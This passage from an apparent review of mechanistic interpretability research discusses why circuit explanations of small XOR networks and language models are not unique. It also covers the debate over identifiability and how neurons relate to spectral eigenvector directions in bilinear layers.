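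They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85 perfect ones. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behave like the formulas' intermediate steps when an experimenter changes their values. They found perfect matches for both formulas, 159 in total.

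As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These results are compatible with the uniqueness theorems, because all the explanations of the XOR network concern one set of known weights. A proof that the function determines the weights wouldn't eliminate any of them. There are many explanations because the criteria for one are loose. A circuit only has to give the right answers on slightly noisy bits, and an interpretation may reduce each neuron's activation to 0 or 1. A CP decomposition, by contrast, has to reproduce every output exactly on every possible input. This strictness makes uniqueness possible, but the resulting decomposition is hardly simpler than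 the layer. An analyst who then groups the neurons or describes them in words faces the same ambiguity.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying a repeated sequence. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other group of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. Their method can detect functional differences, since it found one in small networks trained to use two different rules.

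*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varies defensible choices in the analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Differences between circuits can therefore be harmless in one setting and important in another, and an analyst has to test which is the case.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. One experiment used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate answer is "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the 12 activations from the simpler question about the main character made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer,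 although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons affected the answer but didn't seem to carry information about the particular question, so their role was unclear even though there was no doubt about which neurons they were.

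Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, several can be equally good. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific models, where undetermined parameters needn't spoil predictions within the observed range but do undermine a physical reading of their values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that those who believe in one true algorithm need identifiability most, because without it the evidence can't single out that algorithm. Where the evidence can't do so, researchers should report every explanation that fits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to assess whether a single explanation is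 complete, minimal or generalisable.

### Neurons and spectral directions

The uniqueness theorems apply to neurons, or rank-one terms more generally, but nobody appears to have shown that the terms of a trained layer's CP decomposition are interpretable. The parts that researchers have interpreted are mostly spectral directions, such as the eigenvectors of digit classifiers. These are unique only because the analyst requires orthogonality and, for a single layer, chooses an output direction.

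Spectral directions can still correspond to real structure. In the network of Dooms and colleagues, the constant input ended up in its own direction, although the algorithm doesn't require this. The middle layers also became sparse in the new basis, which orthogonality doesn't guarantee.

The layer that compares two bits shows how the two kinds of part are related. The difference between its outputs, y₀ − y₁, is the single neuron q, the product of two signs. Its eigenvectors split this product into

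¼(a₀ − a₁ + b₀ − b₁)² − ¼(a₀ − a₁ − b₀ + b₁)².

The first square is active exactly when the bits are equal, and the second exactly when they differ, so the eigenvectors are easier to label than the neuron. For y₀ alone, however, each nonzero eigenvalue occurs twice, so the eigenvectors aren't unique. The neurons aren't unique either, because a₀b₀ and a₁b₁ can replace p and q in computing y₀. Only the two outputs together determine p and q. In the negation circuit described earlier, the product seems easier to label than the eigenvectors.
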